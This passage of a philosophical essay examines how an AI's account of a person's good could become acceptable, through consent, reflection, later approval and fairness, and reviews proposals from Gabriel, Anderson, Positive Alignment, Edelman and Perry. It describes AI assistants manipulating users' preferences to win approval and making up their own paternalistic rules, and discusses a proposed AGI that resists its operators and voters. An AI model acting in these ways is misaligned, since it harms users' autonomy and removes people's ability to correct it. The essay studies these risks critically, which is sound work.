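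These arguments are about what is best, and people may care much less about the difference between good and best. Few would swap a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 60% chance of something better and a 40% chance of extinction, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds the qualification that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be barren or hollow. Our own world without its suffering might be worth only a tiny fraction of the best.

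If people's wishes are mostly this modest, an AI's account of their good can contain many errors without ruining their lives. Even an AI with quite different goals could leave people well off if it cared a little about whether they got what they wanted, because a small share of a very rich future's resources would be enough. This argument works only if the AI gives people's own values some weight and its other goals don't require all the resources.

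People in a disappointing future might not complain about it. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, they could change their own preferences, and their children's, until they were highly satisfied with mediocre lives.

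## What would make an AI's account acceptable

People who had changed their own preferences until mediocre lives satisfied them would probably say that they accepted their AI's account of the good. Whether their answer should count depends on what acceptance requires. An account might have to pass any of four tests:

- consent beforehand: Ana agrees, before her assistant starts work, that it may act on the account
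- endorsement on reflection: she approves of the account after considering it, and nobody has manipulated her into approving
- approval afterwards: she looks back at what the assistant did and is glad of it
- fairness: people who reject the account, such as her brother, can still accept the way in which somebody chose it

### Consent and reflection

Before an operation, a surgeon describes the procedure and its risks, and the patient consents or refuses. The developers of an assistant can't describe its next ten years as fully, because much of its account of the good will appear only in how it handles cases that nobody foresaw. Ana might agree to let an assistant look after her long-term well-being and find out months later that it has been turning down invitations whenever she has slept badly. Her agreement also covers only herself. If the assistant arranges her weekends so that her brother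 has to take over the nursing, he can fairly object that he never agreed to this.

Ana's consent would carry more weight if it covered methods as well as aims. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people have preferences about what they will want, and also about how their preferences form. Ana may not mind caring less about her career if this comes from spending time with her father, but she would mind if it came from an assistant telling her every evening how tired she looked. She can rule out those remarks in advance without predicting what she will end up wanting. But she can enforce the rule only if she, or someone acting for her, can find out what the assistant has been doing.

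A stricter test is whether Ana would endorse her AI assistant's account of what is good for her after reflection. She would have to understand the account clearly, hear the objections to it and take time to think. Her conclusion may still depend on which facts she learns first, and someone who has had few opportunities may reflect carefully and still endorse an account that includes far too little. A newer difficulty is that people now think things through with an AI. If Ana asks her assistant for the best objections to its account, the assistant chooses which ones she hears.

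People also endorse general statements and then dislike what follows from them. Gabriel, drawing on Rawls, therefore wants agreement on principles for AI to be stable, meaning that people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. This requirement is sensible, but by then the AI has been influencing those people for some time, and its influence may be part of why they still endorse the principles.

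### Approval that the AI produced

An AI can win someone's later approval by doing them good, but also by changing what they want, as the agent did when it turned the novelist towards jigsaws. It can also control what she compares her life with, for example by never mentioning the colleague who nursed her mother at home and kept her job. Later approval may seem the most natural test of an AI's account, since people judge teachers, surgeons and blunt friends by it. Developers also have a reason to rely on it, because it is easy to measure.

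Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Full-Stack Alignment* that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to separate what a user would have asked for unprompted from what the model suggested and she simply accepted. If she is satisfied at the end, the AI may have understood her or subtly manipulated her, and they see no clear way to tell which.

Approval can therefore rise while becoming weaker evidence that a plan was good. Suppose half of an AI's plans are good for people, who later approve of 90% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones, and regret the rest. They approve of 60% of the plans overall, and 75% of those they approve of are good. Now suppose the AI becomes more persuasive, so that people approve of 99% of its good plans and 80% of its bad ones. The approval rate rises to about 90%, but only about 55% of the approved plans are good. Regret is still informative,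 because about 95% of the plans people regret are bad. The numbers are invented, but the example gives developers some reason to pay more attention to regret than to approval.

Ignoring every approval that an AI has influenced would be too strict. Kanwal and Tran point out that public health campaigns try to change people's wish to smoke, on the grounds that addiction and misinformation helped create that wish. A former smoker's gratitude is partly a result of the campaign, but few people would dismiss it for that reason. Kanwal and Tran add that designers are responsible for how their systems shape preferences as well as for the results.

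So something other than influence has to separate the smoker from the novelist. Edelman and colleagues draw on philosophical work that counts a change of values as an improvement if, from the person's own point of view, the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. Ana may at first believe that a good daughter never takes a night off, and later that a good daughter rests enough to keep going. She can explain what the old belief left out. The novelist can't explain what was wrong with wanting to publish a novel. But a persuasive AI could give her an explanation that might be partly true, such as that she only ever wanted to impress her mother.

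People's own reports are therefore not enough, and other people must do some of the checking. Developers could compare Ana with people who faced the same choice without an assistant or with a different assistant. With her permission, an auditor could read the conversations that led up to her change of mind. A friend could argue the other side to her. An AI that had manipulated her might still pass these checks, but they would be much harder to pass than a question about how satisfied she was.

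### Fair principles instead of true ones

Suppose Ana still endorses the account after all of this. As Gabriel argues, a company that built the same account into everyone's AI would still be imposing it on people who reject it, even if it were true. He also doubts that any existing moral theory captures the whole truth, since each of the main Western ones either has implications that most people find very hard to accept or leaves much undecided. He therefore wants designers to look for principles for AI that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality.

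One idea from political philosophy is that people who regard one another as free and equal can live under shared rules without agreeing about the whole of life. They only have to agree about a limited subject, and they can do so for different reasons. For instance, people with different theories of welfare can all accept a rule that an AI must not deceive its user about her options, without first settling which theory is right. Desire theorists and list theorists can accept it because they can already agree that deception is bad for people, and hedonists can accept it because such lies usually end in distress.

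Fair principles can still be bad. Whole societies have accepted practices that later generations regarded as grave injustices, and Gabriel admits that tying AI too closely to present morality would be a mistake. People also disagree about what is fair. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, Nagel observes that political opponents differ over what is good in human life and what kind of equal respect people owe one another. Ana might think it fair for each adult to choose the aims of their own assistant, while her brother thinks it fair for the family to choose them together. Nagel asks whether some higher kind of impartiality could settle such disputes. If it can't, even a fair procedure will seem like an imposition to some of the people it is supposed to treat fairly.

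### What Gabriel's three routes would settle

Gabriel suggests looking first for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people with different outlooks support for their own reasons. His best candidate is human rights, which people have justified from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. These rights include protection from violence and goods such as food, shelter, health care and education.

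Human rights settle a minimum for well-being. An AI that respected people's rights over their own bodies could not put Ana in a tank without her consent, however blissful she would be there. But human rights would not help it advise her about resigning, because she and her father already have food, shelter and a doctor. Gabriel notes that rights against interference have wide support but give an AI little to aim for, while rights to goods and services give it more but have less support.

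People may also agree less than they appear to. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But companies had produced the largest share, few documents came from Africa, Central Asia or Latin America, and the same words meant different things in different documents. Supporters of a principle of promoting flourishing would probably disagree about its meaning too, since one might have prayer in mind and another pleasure.

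Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably insist on safety. More tentatively, he suggests they would want humans to keep some control over AI, and might want AI to do most for the worst off.

Someone behind a veil of ignorance, who did not know whether she was a hedonist or a nun, would have good reason not to make pleasure the target for everybody. She would prefer an AI that protected things useful in almost any life, such as liberty, income and opportunities, which Rawls called primary goods. The AI could also use these goods to identify the worst off without a theory of welfare, though only roughly, since a rich man in constant pain would count as well off. The main weakness of this approach is that nobody is actually behind the veil, so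 designers have to guess what people would choose there, and their own views are likely to affect the guess.

The remaining route is social choice, which combines people's actual views by a formula or a vote. Suppose Ana's family ranks three ways of looking after her father:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana nurses him | Paid nurse | Care home |
| Her brother | Paid nurse | Care home | Ana nurses him |
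| Her father | Care home | Ana nurses him | Paid nurse |

Two of the three prefer Ana to a paid nurse, two prefer a paid nurse to a care home, and two prefer a care home to Ana. Whatever the assistant recommends, a majority would prefer another option. Kenneth Arrow and later theorists proved that every general method of combining rankings violates at least one of a few mild conditions, so a cleverer formula will not remove the problem.

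Voting still has an advantage over guessing what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, because people who vote for a principle have actually endorsed it. A town could vote on what its library's AI should recommend to children. But a vote is a poor way to find out what is good for the people who lose it. If 60% of the town are atheists, their votes do not make religion worthless to the other 40%. All three approaches are better for deciding what an AI may do to people than for finding out what is good for them.

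### Four proposals

Newer proposals are more specific about who decides what the AI aims at and how someone can refuse it. Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her or a coach that challenges her. Developers would train and test the mode on later outcomes, such as whether people regretted a decision or made progress towards their goals.

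Suppose a man asks every night whether a woman's short replies mean that she has lost interest. Each comforting answer may be reasonable, but after several weeks they have kept him from admitting that she has. The well-being mode would point out the pattern and ask whether he wanted a different kind of help. It does well on consent, because it would briefly explain why whenever it pushed back, and he could overrule it. But low regret is a kind of approval after the fact, and an assistant could achieve it by talking people out of their regret. Anderson and colleagues want explicit limits on manipulation during training, so a lot depends on whether developers can measure manipulation.

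*Positive Alignment*, written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, proposes letting users and communities define flourishing for themselves. It contrasts "consented guidance", where a person authorises an AI to hold her to her own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets the goals. Companies would train general models, and other organisations would offer layers of values to add to them. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Groups could copy a layer and change it, or stop using it.

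The argument for this arrangement is that knowledge about good lives is spread among the people who live them, so any central definition ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. But leaving an assistant may be harder than it sounds. After ten years, Ana's assistant has information about her father's medicines, her moods and most of her friends, and a rival might have to start without any of it.

Edelman and colleagues argue that neither a record of preferences nor a written principle is enough for an AI to represent what people value. The principle "Be helpful", for example, does not settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They recommend "thick" models of value, which have enough structure to include a person's reasons and the social meaning of what she does.

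Their main example is an experiment by Klingefjord and colleagues, who asked people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed the participants, trying to get past slogans and learn what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some who began with "don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up caring whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether moving from one such value to another would make a person wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

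That is encouraging evidence that people can accept an account they partly disagree with. But the participants had just discussed their values with a language model, which may have made them more likely to approve. The procedure also turned a religious rule into a concern about mentors, and some believers would reply that they valued the rule itself.

The most radical proposal is that liberal democracies should build AGI that follows no person's or group's intentions. It would support human welfare, respect human rights and resist anyone who tried to take it over, as a good university resists politicians who want to dictate its results. The argument is that an AGI that always tried to do what its operators wanted would make them enormously powerful, and even if the first operators were kind, someone would almost certainly abuse that power eventually. To resist, the AGI would need goals of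 its own, and it might acquire others by accident, such as a preference that people not crowd into big cities. People would freely go along with these goals as their side of a mutually beneficial arrangement.

Such an AGI would at least refuse to help a government run Ana's life. But if it can resist a dictator, it can probably also resist voters who have changed their minds. Constitutional courts resist majorities too, but judges retire and people can amend constitutions. Sparrow would still call this AGI a master. Its defenders can reply that an AGI with an operator is a more dangerous master.

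| Proposal | Who decides | What the AI aims at | How a person can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in mode (Anderson and colleagues) | The provider designs the mode, and the user chooses her role and goals | Later outcomes, such as less regret | Leave it off, overrule it or change the role |
| User-authored flourishing (*Positive Alignment*) | Users and communities, within safety limits | Whatever idea of flourishing they choose | Change the layer of values or switch to another |
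| Thick models of value (Edelman and colleagues) | The people whose values it records, in a format that researchers design | Values that people would stand by on reflection | Contest the record, which is harder if an institution relies on it |
| AGI that follows nobody's intentions | Its designers at first, and later partly the AGI | Welfare and rights, plus some goals of its own | No clear way |

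### Paternalism

An assistant that looks after people's long-term good will sometimes resist what they ask for. *Positive Alignment* compares it to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients want better judgement than their own but keep the final choice. Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism similarly, by letting users choose the assistant's mode, see its reasons and overrule it. They concede that some paternalism remains, because defaults and labels also steer people. If a company called one mode "basic" and another "thrive", many users would pick "thrive" without asking what it did. Anderson and colleagues want someone to audit the defaults and labels too.

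Letting people overrule the assistant creates a problem when their own instructions conflict. Suppose Ana tells it on Sunday not to let her email her employer after midnight, then orders it to send him an email at 1 a.m. on Tuesday. Obeying would make Sunday's instruction useless, but refusing would override what she wants now because of what she wanted on Sunday. The best answer may be to hold the email until breakfast, which usually does her little harm and leaves the decision to her. But this is acceptable only because Ana set the rule herself. An assistant that made up its own rules about when to believe her would be paternalistic even if the delay was just as short.

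Rawls thought that people behind the veil would permit some paternalism as a kind of insurance. Any of them might turn out to be a child, to have a mental disability or to have strong irrational inclinations, and so might throw away primary goods, which people need whatever they value. This would support an assistant that refused to empty Ana's savings account during a breakdown. But people behind the veil do not know whether they care more about pleasure or devotion, so the argument would not support an assistant that held back her resignation because it rated pleasure higher.

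### People who never agreed

Ana can opt in only for herself, but a coach that helps her keep two evenings a week free may leave her brother with two more nights of nursing. Anderson and colleagues reply that a well-being mode needs added constraints to prevent harm to others, preserve a shared basis of fact, and keep the assistant from challenging some groups of users more than others. They are right, but somebody then has to decide what counts as harming her brother, and Ana may think it is simply his turn. The case of the parent who buys the homeschooling package is harder, because the child has not opted in and the package will help form the values by which the child later judges it.

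Pluralism also needs limits. Without them, the village where girls don't go to school could write its own layer of values, and its assistants could teach girls to want a dry house and a polite husband. *Positive Alignment* rejects the idea that all values are equally acceptable. It would anchor AI to values that recur across many cultures, such as bodily safety and the ability to form relationships, and to values that leave room for liberty and disagreement. It also admits that nobody can steer AI from a "view from nowhere", and that many people will find any version less than ideal or even harmful.

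Its remedy is to spread decisions across many bodies and let people leave. But the right to leave does little for a ten-year-old girl who has never heard of another assistant. Someone outside the village would have to set a rule, perhaps that every child's AI must tell the child about schools, and some parents would see that as an attack on how they live.

Companies already set such limits. According to *Positive Alignment*, OpenAI changed some of its rules for models after consulting the public, but rejected proposals to allow custom political content and erotica because of the risks. Pluralists can reasonably reply that a short list of limits imposes much less on people than a full theory of the good, and that people can contest the list in public. Even so, fairness to people who disagree has limits, and those beyond them will live with an account they never accepted.

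### Doing without a benevolent AI

Perry (2023), in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, rejects the project of making AI benevolent. Perry argues that even asking how to do it hands over decisions that belong to people, and assumes that human values are stable enough to write down. Perry, who studies psychology and works as a coach, thinks that the values people can put into words are products of their experience, their culture and often their traumas. Someone who keeps choosing abusive partners may sincerely say that she wants to feel safe, loved and protected. But she has learned to look for these things in the wrong people, so an AI that helped her pursue them as she understands them would harm her.

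Perry prefers tools that widen the choices people can imagine. In one example, Jimmy tells a chatbot diary that everything is terrible. It asks him what "everything" is, when he has felt like this before and what those occasions had in common. He turns out to be upset because a girl didn't laugh at his jokes. Over time he learns to recognise the thought that he isn't worth people's time as a habit, and it affects him much less. The chatbot helps him without giving advice or needing a theory of what is good for him.

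The diary is less neutral than it sounds. By telling Jimmy that he talks like someone generalising from a bad feeling, it suggests that the feeling is a poor guide to how things are. If his friends do treat him badly, he needs to hear something else. Perry accepts that the people who train such a tool will influence it significantly. Edelman and colleagues could reply that they do not treat values as fixed, since they want models of value that allow for growth and reflection.

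Even so, people have much less to accept in Perry's diary than in the other proposals, because it takes no action and Jimmy can close it whenever he likes. That also limits what it can do. Ana could use it to work out whether she wants to resign, but her father, in pain at three in the morning, needs something that can work the pump.
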